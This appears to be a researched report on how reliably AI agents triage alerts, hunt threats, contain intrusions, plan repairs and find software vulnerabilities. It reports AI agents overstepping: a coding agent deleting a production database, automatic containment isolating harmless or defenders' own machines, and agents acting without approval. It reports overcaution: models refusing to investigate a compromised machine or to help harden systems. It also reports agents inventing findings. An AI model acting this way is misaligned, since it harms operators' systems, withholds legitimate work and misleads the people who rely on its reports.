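- **Dependence on earlier answers:** a mistake on one question makes the questions that build on it unanswerable.

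They rank the causes for each model but don't publish how often each one occurred. Loops and wrong commands rank highest for the Llama models. GPT-4o typically quit after four or five failed attempts. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the most common cause is dependence on an earlier answer, followed by wrong commands.

The newer models fail much less often, but a larger share of GPT-5's failures are hard to notice. When an agent gives up or runs out of turns, an analyst can see that there is no answer, but a wrong answer looks the same as a right one. Wrong answers make up 77% of GPT-5's failures, compared with 42% of GPT-4o's. About one in six of the answers GPT-5 gave was wrong, and about one in eight of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's.

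SIABENCH also gives a fairly clean measure of how much guidance helps. The agent normally receives one question at a time. When Jajodia and colleagues gave it all the questions for a case at once, GPT-5's score fell by 11 to 15 points in every category, for example from 88.4% to 74.7% on network cases. The model, evidence and questions were the same, and the only difference was that the agent had to set the order of work itself. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) likewise reports that models do better when they follow a fixed sequence of analytical steps than when they reason freely.

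An agent that is given no questions to answer has to decide for itself what is worth reporting. The AWS agent that Begimher and colleagues tested had to do this, and missed more than half of the new findings expected of it.

### Reading logs line by line

A search can miss the right record, so an alternative is to have the model read all the records. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with audit logs, in which an operating system records low-level events such as file access, program starts and network connections. The benchmark contains 51 short scenarios from Windows and Linux machines. The models had no tools. They read the logs in consecutive chunks, and a program combined their findings.

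In the main tasks, the models had to find movement from one machine to another, persistence mechanisms (anything the attacker leaves behind to regain access later), and data theft. The table adds together the results from the paper's two sets of logs.

| Model | Movement found (of 24) | Persistence found (of 9) | Theft found (of 7) | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
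| GPT-5 mini | 5 | 7 | 5 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 8 | 7 | 124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 | 7 | 7 | 84 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 4 | 3 | 42 |

Data theft was the easiest to spot, with three of the five models finding every case. Movement between machines was the hardest. GPT-5 missed 22 of 24 cases, and even the best model missed half.

The two Gemini models found far more attacks than GPT-5 did, but most of the activity they reported was harmless. Real attacks made up 17% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports, compared with 61% of GPT-5's. Bigger models were not reliably better, since Gemini 2.5 Flash found as many attacks as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro with a third fewer false reports.

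In Anand and colleagues' results, false reports never exceed 0.1% of all log lines, but a computer produces log lines so quickly that even a low rate adds up. In one of the two sets, the logs for the movement task cover about eight minutes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made 33 false reports on them and GPT-5 made 3. At GPT-5's rate, the logs from a single machine would lead to about 500 false reports a day. An ordinary day would probably produce fewer, because some of the harmless logs came from moments when another detector had raised a false alarm. Even so, no SOC could have these models read everything from thousands of machines. They are practical only where an alert has already narrowed the logs down to a few minutes, as the benchmark assumes.

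Unusual names (of files, for example) and large volumes of activity seem to be the main triggers of the false reports. These models tended to be too suspicious, whereas most of the triage agents in the previous section leaned towards dismissal. In a separate task, where the models only had to decide whether the logs showed an attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 134 of 166 harmless chunks and GPT-5 flagged 15. One likely reason for the false reports is that the models had no information about what was normal on the machine, so anything odd could look like an attack. The instructions for the movement task were also to report all "potential" movement, which invites over-reporting.

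The log format also affected the results, and the effect varied by model. The table above uses condensed logs, in which each line describes one program acting on one object. On five Linux persistence cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro found four mechanisms in the condensed logs, with eight false reports, and all five in the original logs, with no false reports. GPT-5 mini found four in the condensed logs but only two in the originals. An organisation therefore can't assume that a model's published score will hold for its own log format. All five models date from 2025, and each task had only seven to 24 instances, so small differences between the models mean little.

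### Judging how far an attack got

An investigator also has to establish whether an attack succeeded, because a SOC responds very differently to a failed attempt than to a break-in. The evidence for either is often spread over several logs.

*SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. A web request contains a command to print a server's list of user accounts, and the web application's log records that the server answered with a success code. This shows that the request arrived, but not that the command ran. The server's audit log shows that the command ran, and the network traffic shows lines from the account list leaving the server. An analyst needs all three records to conclude that the attacker got the data.

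Wang and colleagues simulated 29 attacks and prepared 216 extracts from the logs. They searched the logs in advance, selected the relevant records and linked matching entries across sources, so the model only has to decide whether an extract shows preparation, execution, a visible result, or too little evidence to tell.

The best of eight models was right 44.4% of the time. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time, since the extracts are spread evenly over the four answers. Two human reviewers working separately agreed on 91.7% of the extracts, so the question has a reasonably clear answer.

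Wang and colleagues also split each model's explanation into separate claims, then scored how well the evidence supported the claims and how many of the key points they covered. The best combined score was 54.9%, and some correct answers rested on faulty reasoning.

These models did much worse than the agents in BOTS, even though they had better evidence than any agent in a SOC is likely to get. Guidance therefore can't explain all the differences between tests. The answer to a BOTS question, such as an address or a file name, is usually written somewhere in the logs. To say how far an attack got, the model has to weigh several records and recognise when they are not enough.

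### Hunting without an alert

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests threat hunting with 106 recorded attack procedures from a public collection. A simulator combines the recordings into longer campaigns, shifts their timestamps and disguises the names in them, so that a model can't rely on having seen them before. Each case is a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. The agent queries the database and has to submit the exact time of every malicious event.

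Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* adds that each agent had at most 50 queries and received a threat briefing. The agents therefore had no specific hints, but they did know that there was something to find. Black Hat MEA also gives these results:

| Model | Malicious events flagged | Coverage score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.49% | 0.46 | $17.98 |
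| GPT-5 | 2.24% | 0.17 | $1.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.44% | not given | $0.19 |

The published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 differ widely, apparently because they use different measures. According to the paper's abstract, the model found 3.8% of malicious events. Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, announced that the model detected "an average of 46% of attack evidence per MITRE tactic", which is evidently the coverage score in the table. The small difference between 3.8% and 4.49% probably comes from different sets of runs, since the abstract covers five models and the announcement covers eleven.

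The 3.8% is the share of individual malicious log records that the agent flagged. The 46% is an average over tactics, the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue's categories for what an attacker is trying to achieve. Neither Simbian's announcement nor Black Hat MEA explains what counts as detected within a tactic.

The score probably counts units larger than log records, such as attack procedures for which the agent flagged at least one record. Jacobs (2026), in *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks*, reports that Claude's scores ranged from 63% on its best tactic down to 25% on Collection, the gathering of data to steal. If these were shares of log records, Claude would have flagged about a quarter or more of the total, far above 3.8%.

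The right measure depends on the purpose of the hunt. If the aim is to detect an intrusion, one correct flag can be enough, because an analyst can take over from there. In that case, the 3.8% figure understates the agent's usefulness, and the coverage score is closer to what a SOC needs. But a team that wants to remove the attacker needs a much fuller account than an agent provides by flagging one record in 25.

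Chona and colleagues set the pass mark at 50% recall on every tactic. Claude reached that level on 5 of 13 tactics, and none of the other four models in the paper reached it on any.

Some agents ran out of queries, but Jacobs reports that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also often stopped early because they had concluded that the task was complete. Unlike a BOTS question, which ends when the agent has an answer, a hunt has no natural end because the hunter doesn't know how many malicious events there are.

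Opus 4.6 flagged about three times as many events as Gemini 3 Flash, at about 95 times the cost per run. An Opus run cost $18, which is modest for one investigation but would add up quickly for a SOC that hunted through every machine's logs each day.

### What the hunting test leaves out

The benchmark's answer key comes from rules written in Sigma, a public format for describing suspicious patterns in logs. A SOC that ran the same rules over the same logs would presumably get an alert for most of these events without using an agent. The rules might also raise many false alarms, so running them would not necessarily be a good substitute for an agent. But the main reason to hunt is to find attacks that no rule covers, and a test with an answer key built from rules provides little evidence of whether agents can find them.

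Every case also contains an attack, so the results don't show how often an agent would report an intrusion that never happened. Most hunts on a real network find nothing, and the work on audit logs suggests that false reports could be a serious problem.

A hunter would search more than Windows logs. *LEGION* (2026) describes a simulated company whose employees send email, open files and use cloud services in daily and weekly patterns. The simulation generates hundreds of thousands of events, and its attacks include campaigns that last several days and move from one user's identity to another. An agent in that environment would have to connect events that look harmless on their own.

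Simbian sells SOC agents, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that models fail unless they have a sophisticated harness around them. Every model in the benchmark ran in a simple loop, so the results don't test that claim. Simbian says its own techniques have achieved 95% accuracy in customers' networks, but it doesn't explain in its announcement how it measured this or what it counted as accurate. The GPT-5 results on SIABENCH suggest that a better-organised agent scores higher, but the gain was 11 to 15 points, far smaller than the gap between 4% and 95%.

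Newer models may do better, although this was not always so in Simbian's test. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* lists Claude Opus 4.7 among the models tested, but the older Opus 4.6 came first. Every model in that test dates from April 2026 or earlier, whereas the BOTS study included later ones such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6.

### Invented findings

Agents seem to miss or misread evidence more often than they invent it. Of the 11 models in SIABENCH, only o3-mini and the two smaller Llama models had invented answers among their three main causes of failure. Anand and colleagues found that when a model correctly identified an attack, its explanation usually described the key steps without adding false details. Canale's triage test had a similar result.

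Agents do still invent findings outside benchmarks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attackers had used Claude to run intrusions with little human involvement. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have valid passwords that did not work. The attackers had to check its results before relying on them.

The attackers could test a password by trying to log in, but defenders often have no check that quick. If an agent wrongly reports that an intruder copied the customer database, analysts may need days to disprove it, and by then the organisation may already have warned its customers. A false report that a server is clean could do more harm, because nobody would have a reason to look at the server again.

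## Can agents contain and repair a compromised system?

Agents can usually find the obvious damage on a compromised machine and suggest sensible first repairs, but they rarely plan a complete repair. In a test with ten compromised machines and 23 models, no model found and planned to fix everything on any machine. There is less evidence on agents that carry out containment themselves. In one simulation, about one automatic action in eight hit a harmless target.

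### What a wrong action costs

Most responses to an intrusion combine a few basic actions.

| Action | How to undo it | Cost if the target was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Reconnect it | Its users and any services that depend on it stop working |
| Disable an account | Re-enable it | A person, or a program that logs in with the account, loses access |
| Block an address | Remove the rule | Traffic to a customer, supplier or shared cloud service stops |
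| Delete a file | Restore a backup, if one exists | Data disappears or a program breaks, and investigators lose evidence |
| Change a configuration | Restore the old setting, if someone recorded it | A service fails, sometimes not until the next restart |

*Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a cheat sheet for security managers, separates changes that an agent can undo by itself, such as disabling an account, from deletions, which are reversible only with a backup, if at all. A reversible action can often do the same job. An agent can disable a firewall rule instead of deleting it, or quarantine a suspicious file so that it can't run but investigators can still examine it.

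Reversing an action does not reverse its consequences. The security company Cyber Insight (2026) gives the example of suspicious activity on an account that approves supplier payments, shortly before a payment run. If the account is disabled and the activity turns out to be harmless, an administrator can re-enable it in seconds, but the suppliers may already have missed their payment. If the activity is an attack, leaving the account active could cost far more.

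An action is also reversible only if someone notices the mistake and still has access. An agent that isolates the server administrators use to manage the network may cut off the connection they need to restore it.

### Containment without approval

Canale compared automatic containment with human review in his simulated company, which faced 73 attacks over two days. He fed the triage model's verdicts on those attacks into a response simulator. Under the automatic policy, a malicious verdict with at least 80% confidence led to immediate isolation, a benign verdict closed the alert, and a person reviewed the rest.

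Automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert. It also cut reviews from 76 a day to 6. But it contained only 17 attacks, compared with 32 under human review. The medians may overstate the gain in speed because they cover different sets of attacks, and the 17 may have been the clearer cases.

The automatic policy took 16 actions a day, of which 2 were against harmless targets, such as an engineer working on an incident. Raising the required confidence to 95% reduced this only to 1.3 wrongful actions out of 14. The model was therefore highly confident in most of its wrongful isolations, so the stricter threshold did not prevent them. An engineer's behaviour during an incident is unusual, so a model can correctly detect it even when it should not act. *PocketAgents* (2026), which describes a library of defensive agents, also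 treats deciding to act as a separate problem from recognising suspicious behaviour.

In this simulation, missed attacks were a bigger problem than wrongful isolations. The automatic policy missed attacks because the model closed their alerts. An organisation could keep the fast isolation and have a person check the alerts the model judges benign, although that would bring back many of the reviews.

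*BlueSTAR* (2026) reports a much worse result from a live attack on a test network. The attacker exploited a misconfigured certificate system, which can let an ordinary user obtain a certificate in an administrator's name. GPT-4o-mini read the raw stream of security events and issued 469 response actions in eight minutes. The test system logged these actions but did not execute them. If executed, 313 would have isolated the defender's own machine, and another 5 would have deleted an account that the certificate authority needs to function. Only 18 actions had a correct target, and the other 133 were noise or impossible to execute.

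The precision of 3.8% is a poor measure of how often such an agent makes mistakes. The model's requests to isolate the machine had no effect, so it could keep repeating them, and the 313 requests may be a single mistake repeated. In live use, however, the first request would have disabled the defence.

The researchers also tested a tiered design, in which the model works from selected signals instead of raw events. The model took four actions against the same attack, all of them correct. Two revoked the attacker's certificate and two deleted the attacker's account, although disabling the account would have been easier to reverse. Both results come from a single attack and a small model from 2024, so they are weak evidence of a current agent's error rate.

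### A test on ten compromised machines

Most of the evidence on repair comes from *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The researchers set up eight Linux and two Windows cloud servers, attacked each one over the network, and saved a copy of its disk. They chose the attacks to resemble those on 372 real compromised cloud hosts. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions can trigger an alert, and the rest only leave traces on the disk.

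The agent receives the read-only disk copy, the alerts, and the results of vulnerability and configuration scans. It has to report on the intrusion and the machine's weaknesses, then write a remediation plan. All 23 models used the same harness.

Security experts divided the expected results into 280 checkpoints. A checkpoint is worth up to three points for detection, one each for finding the problem, citing evidence and identifying the right cause. It is worth up to two points for planning: one for a correct fix and one for completeness, which includes verifying the fix and considering its side effects. Some checkpoints count towards only one of the two scores.

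Three language models graded every report, and the final score is the average of their grades. A human expert regraded reports on 60 checkpoints, and the expert's grades closely matched the models' grades (correlation of 0.96).

| Model | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (nine machines) | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
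| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |
| Average of all 23 models | 67.5% | 47.2% |

(The averages in the last row follow from the published scores.)

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average across detection and planning, at 72.4%, but this figure excludes one machine, which a worm had infected through a malicious software package. Opus 4.7 refused to investigate that machine on every attempt. If the refusals counted as zero, its average would fall to 65.1%, behind six other models. On the other nine machines, it led every other model by more than four points.

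These refusals were easy to notice because the model produced no report. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) warns that an agent could instead leave a system exposed while reporting that the task is complete. In that study, models refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system and 34.3% of those for malware analysis. The study covered requests from people, who can rephrase a refused request or do the work by hand. An agent may not be able to do either.

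Newer model versions generally did better in SecRespond. The Claude Opus series' planning score rose from 56.4% to 65.7% over three releases, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly below Gemini 3 Flash.

### A repair that lets the attacker back in

One of the ten machines ran Linux with a weak password for root, the account that has full control of the system. The attacker guessed the password, installed a program that mines cryptocurrency, and cleared the login records. The attacker also left three persistence mechanisms:

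- a scheduled task
- a system service with a name that makes it look like an update tool
- a change to .bashrc, a script that runs when root opens a command line.

All 23 models found the mining program, the scheduled task and the service, but 15 scored zero for detecting the change to .bashrc.

Suppose an administrator follows a plan from one of those 15 models. The administrator stops the miner, deletes its file, removes the scheduled task and the service, and sets a strong root password. Processor use returns to normal and the alerts stop.

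When someone later logs in as root, perhaps to check the repair, the system runs .bashrc, including the line the attacker added. That line might download the miner again, or it might connect to the attacker's server and let the attacker control the machine again with root's permissions. The new password doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to log in.

An incomplete repair can leave the SOC with less warning than it had before. The SOC has removed the program that triggered the alarm and probably closed the case, but the attacker still has a way in.

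Of the eight models that detected the change, only Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7 Max received full marks for their plans to remove it.

Other plans would have left the original way in open, so the attacker could repeat the attack. On one Windows machine, the attacker had guessed a weak help-desk password and then exploited a service with overly loose permissions. Most agents planned to remove the attacker's persistence mechanisms, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed fixing the password and the permissions.

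### Why agents miss persistence mechanisms

Detection averaged 75.4% for what Wang and colleagues call intrusion entities (malicious processes, files and network addresses) and 58.8% for persistence mechanisms. A running cryptocurrency miner tends to raise alerts because it uses the processor and contacts an outside server, while a persistence line in .bashrc does nothing until someone logs in.

To find silent persistence mechanisms, an agent has to check every place where an attacker could have hidden one. Most agents followed the alerts instead. In the mining attack, 16 of the 23 models scored zero on the checkpoint for systematically searching for persistence mechanisms.

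Agents still did far better than a commercial scanner, an older kind of tool that compares a disk's contents with known malware and a fixed set of rules. When Wang and colleagues ran the scanner, it scored 43.6% on intrusion entities but only 2.1% on persistence mechanisms.

### Why planning scored lower than detection

All 23 models scored lower on planning than on detection. The gap ranged from 8.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 34.7 for GPT-5.5. Part of the gap arises because an agent can't plan to remove something it hasn't found. Planning scores for persistence mechanisms averaged only about 37%.

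The plans also tended to be incomplete rather than wrong. For example, an agent would correctly advise stopping a malicious process but would not mention replacing the stolen passwords or blocking the connection to the attacker. On one machine, the plans almost never included a check that the company's own application still worked after the cleanup. On another, few plans proposed repeating the attack after the software update to confirm that it no longer succeeded.

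A correct fix without any verification earns only half the planning points, so the gap looks larger than it would if only the correctness of each fix counted. GPT-5.5's score of 36.0% therefore doesn't mean that nearly two-thirds of its fixes were wrong. The missing checks still matter, because without them the SOC would not know whether the repair had worked or had broken something else.

Much of the problem seems to be that agents do not work through a full procedure, even when they know how to do the individual steps. Wang and colleagues gave some models a written routine based on a security response team's experience, which contained no information about the ten machines. GPT-5.4's planning score on the mining attack rose from 26% to 83%. For persistence mechanisms across all the machines, Claude Opus 4.7's detection score rose from 68% to 88% and its planning score from 49% to 75%.

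The written routine also came with templates for the reports and the remediation plan, so some of the gain may come from plans that matched the scoring criteria more closely. The routine reduced GLM-5.1's detection score by 12 points on one machine and 11 on another. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model stopped looking when it reached the end of the listed categories.

### Plans that nobody carried out

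SecRespond grades written plans, so it doesn't test whether the repairs would work. The agent also studies a disk copy, which doesn't change during the investigation. On a live machine, a persistence mechanism could restart the miner during the cleanup, or the attacker could notice the response and move elsewhere.

The benchmark also doesn't show how often a plan would do harm. Graders were told to give a fix no planning points if it could cause data loss or an outage and the plan didn't mention the risk. But a fix also gets no points if the agent leaves it out, so a low score could reflect either unmentioned risks or missing fixes.

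The instructions for the two Windows machines warned that another agent would run the plan's commands unattended on a production server. They prohibited commands that would cut off administrators' access, for example by deleting a legitimate administrator's key. The Linux instructions had no such rule, but they recommended quarantine or backup over deletion.

### Damage in production

Many organisations already let AI take actions like these. Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* (2026) describes a survey of 1,500 IT professionals by the software company Ivanti. Half reported that AI isolates risky devices on its own, and 46% that it applies patches or fixes. Sixteen percent reported AI errors that had reached production systems. The survey covers IT operations in general, so this last figure does not show how often security agents cause damage.

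There seems to be no well-documented public case of a defensive agent causing serious damage in production. *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities* (Richter, 2026) recounts one of the closest cases, the PocketOS incident of April 2026, in which a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was not doing security work, but a defensive agent with the same access could make the same mistake.

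The lack of publicly reported mistakes by defensive agents is only weak evidence that the agents are safe. Companies have little reason to publicise such mistakes, and a wrongly isolated server can look like an ordinary outage.

*Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves* (Cawley, October 2026) covers a report from Illumio, which sells software that limits how attacks spread through a network. Illumio's report is based on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. According to *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Help Net Security, 2026), 70% of them said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Three-quarters had experienced at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter said an AI agent had started an action nobody had approved.

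The survey is reasonable evidence that organisations are giving agents more authority and that many have had problems. It can't show how often AI recommends a risky change, because that would require independently judging each recommendation in a sample. "Issue or warning sign" is a broad category, and the figures don't separate security agents from other AI systems. Illumio also has a commercial interest in the results, since its products restrict what systems can reach.

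Respondents may not know how often their agents make mistakes. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, so the true number of unapproved actions could be higher than reported.

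## How reliable are agents at finding and fixing software vulnerabilities?

AI agents now find thousands of real flaws in widely used software. Security firms that checked more than 6,000 flaws reported by Anthropic's models confirmed 94% of them. Agents are much worse at judging whether a flaw matters for security. An Anthropic scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, a program for transferring data over the internet. Curl's maintainers agreed that 41 were real problems, but accepted only 5 as vulnerabilities. Agents also propose fixes, but at curl a person usually had to write the final version.

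### Confirming a flaw by running the program

A vulnerability is a bug, or flaw in a program, that an attacker can use to do harm. When an agent makes a claim about how a program behaves, anyone with a copy can try to reproduce that behaviour. Claims about intrusions can be harder to check because they concern past events, and the logs may not hold enough evidence to settle them.

Suppose an agent reports that a program crashes when it receives a user name longer than 64 characters. A tester can check this in minutes by sending such a name. An input or short script that triggers a flaw is called a proof of concept. If it works, the tester knows that the bug exists, but if it doesn't, the claim remains unproven.

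A patch is a code change meant to remove a flaw. A regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work. Developers look for regressions by rerunning the program's existing tests.

A working proof of concept shows that a program misbehaves, but not that the misbehaviour helps an attacker. In 2022, somebody reported that curl could loop endlessly if a server closed a certain type of connection in the middle of a message. The bug was real, but the reporter and Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability. Stenberg decided that it was not, because it seriously affected only applications that already let transfers run forever, and a server could stall those anyway by sending nothing.

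Somebody other than the agent also has to run the proof of concept, since an agent can invent the result. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) shows an AI-written report that named a nonexistent function and described a crash that never happened, with made-up output from a debugging tool. Running a program confirms only reported flaws, so the ones an agent misses are as hard to detect here as they are in triage.

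### Judging code without running it

Models that only read code report far too many flaws. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) gave models 150 functions (small units of a program) written in C, Java or Python, and asked whether each was vulnerable. The published rates imply that 78 were vulnerable and 72 were not.

| Model | Vulnerable functions caught (of 78) | Sound functions flagged (of 72) | False-positive rate |
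|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 66 | 7 | 9.7% |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 24 | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 33 | 45.8% |

Unlike most of the triage agents, which tended to dismiss alerts, these models tend to flag safe code as vulnerable. Dahiya and colleagues suggest that this is because security training data contains too many examples of vulnerable code. The problem was worst in C, where four of the six general-purpose models caught at least 95% of the vulnerable functions, but no more than 58% of the functions each one flagged were vulnerable. Ordinary C code can look vulnerable because it manages memory by hand, as do many of the functions with serious flaws.

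About half of these functions were vulnerable, far more than in real software. If we assume, for scale, that 50 of a program's 10,000 functions were flawed, Opus 4.7 would catch about 46 of them and wrongly flag roughly 3,600 sound ones. SuperIntel's model would catch 42 and wrongly flag about 970. Even the best model in the table would therefore be little use on a large program unless something else checked its reports.

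The researchers work for SuperIntel and argue that security needs specialised models like theirs. Their model raised four fewer false positives than Codex 5.3 and caught two more vulnerabilities, a difference small enough to be chance in a test of 150 functions.

### Testing an application from the outside

Dahiya and colleagues also built five web applications, including a shop and a bank, with 118 known flaws. This time the agents had user accounts but couldn't see the source code, so they had to attack the running applications as a hired tester would.

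The researchers compared four approaches, all with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Approach | Flaws found (of 118) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction, with a command line and web requests | 17 | 14% |
| The same, plus a browser and a professional web-testing tool | 36 | 31% |
| Those tools, plus a prescribed method for each type of flaw | 83 | 70% |
| A prescribed method without those tools, and a fixed program that confirms each flaw | 68 | 58% |

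(The totals follow from the published results for each application.)

The prescribed method helped more than the extra tools did. One common flaw lets a user read another user's record by changing the number in a web address. When agents looked for this flaw without a method, they tried pages more or less at random and lost track of which user they were logged in as. With the method, the agent logs in as two users, lists every page that takes a record number, and requests the first user's records as the second user.

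In the fourth approach, a fixed program decides whether the attempt worked. It confirms this flaw only if the second user's response contains the first user's data, a normal response does not, and the page isn't a generic one. The researchers say this check can't produce false positives "by construction", but elsewhere they put its false-positive rate below 20%. They publish no count that would show which claim is right. A fixed check can also be wrong about the application's rules, for instance if the two users are supposed to share a record.

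A run with a different model shows why such a check is needed. Using the same prescribed method, Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 48 of the 118 flaws and made 45 false reports, so barely half of its findings were real. In longer runs, it stopped following the method and went back to random probing. GPT-5.4 could not complete the work because it kept refusing to continue.

The paper's abstract gives much lower figures for the first two approaches, 4–8% and 10–19%. The top of each range matches the results for two of the five applications (4 and 10 of 53 flaws), so the abstract may describe an earlier version of the test. The claim that a method quadruples detection is also roughly true of those two applications, but across all five the number of flaws found rises from 36 to 83, a factor of 2.3. The researchers designed both the applications and the method, which probably also improved the method's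 results.

### A contest with no human help

The largest public test of finding and fixing flaws together is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Seven teams competed in the final in August 2025, each with a system it had built to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, says teams scored points for finding flaws, proving they existed and patching them correctly, and that the rules prohibited human involvement.

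The organisers of the AIxCC competition planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. They spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $152 for each successful task.

DARPA later published higher rates, 86% found and 68% patched. The same counts give these rates when divided by 63 instead of 70, so the organisers probably excluded some challenges after the presentation. In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%.

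These totals pool the results of all seven teams, so a flaw counts as found if any one system found it. An organisation would normally run a single system. The second-best system, from Trail of Bits, found 28 flaws and patched 19, according to NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*, so it missed more than half of the planted flaws.

The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that the systems patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the 6 in C programs. On planted flaws, the teams had done about equally well in both languages. The sample is small, but such a large difference is hard to attribute to chance, and it suggests that success on planted flaws does not guarantee success on real ones.

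### How many of Claude Mythos Preview's findings were real

The contest systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding flaws for general release. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and hired six security firms to check the results.

By May, the firms (and in a few cases Anthropic) had assessed 1,752 reported flaws that the model had rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that 1,587 of these (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were as severe as the model had claimed. About 28% were therefore real but overrated.

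Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count that covers all its models and every level of severity. On 2 November 2026 it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates reported by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Sent to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

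The 94% may not hold for all 37,966 candidates. The firms have reviewed about one in six, giving priority to those that looked most serious, and the rest could be less reliable. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without an outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

"Valid" is also a broad category that includes flaws someone had already reported and flaws maintainers are unlikely to fix because an attacker could not normally reach the affected code. The firms judge whether a flaw exists, but only the maintainers can say whether it matters to their users.

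A patch is stronger evidence, because it means someone who knows the code thought the flaw worth fixing. Only 12% of the flaws sent to maintainers have a patch so far, but the rest are not necessarily false or trivial. Many maintainers are volunteers with more reports than they can handle, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down. A software company fixing its own code can work much faster. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

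### When the reports to curl were invented

curl shows what happens at the receiving end. Its 176,000 lines of C run in phones, cars, televisions and servers, and Stenberg has published detailed counts of the vulnerability reports it receives.

curl paid rewards for vulnerabilities from April 2019. Until 2025, more than 15% of reports turned out to describe one. People had always sent in worthless reports in the hope of a reward, but these were easy to recognise and took little time to reject.

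AI-written reports took longer to assess because they looked competent. In December 2023, a user reported that curl's code for WebSocket connections could write past the end of its allotted memory. The report was well written and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes and found nothing wrong. He asked where the fault was, received a series of invented answers, and closed the case that afternoon. He could not be certain that a language model had written the replies, but they showed several signs of it.

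In 2025 the share of confirmed reports fell below 5%. CoClaw, a website that retells the episode, cites a July 2025 post in which Stenberg said that three or four people typically worked on each report, for 30 minutes to three hours each. If one report in twenty described a real vulnerability, the team would have worked between 30 and 240 hours for every vulnerability it confirmed.

The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, after confirming 87 vulnerabilities and paying out more than $100,000. In *The pressure* and earlier posts, Stenberg (2026) describes bad reports that did not come straight from a model. Some people exaggerated whatever they found, and he suspects that AI had misled some of the more careful reporters too.

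### When the reports were real

The invented reports almost disappeared within months. By April 2026, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at 15–16%, even though curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025. The end of the rewards may have driven away some of the worst reporters, but better models must explain much of the change, since the use of AI did not decline. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months had involved AI. Many reports now come with a good proof of concept, which used to be one of the hardest parts of the reporter's job.

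curl's maintainers also use AI themselves. Over eight to ten months, scans with tools from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, including probably a dozen or more for vulnerabilities.

The Mythos Preview scan in May came after those tools had already found the easier bugs. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were limitations that curl's documentation already described. The scan also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives.

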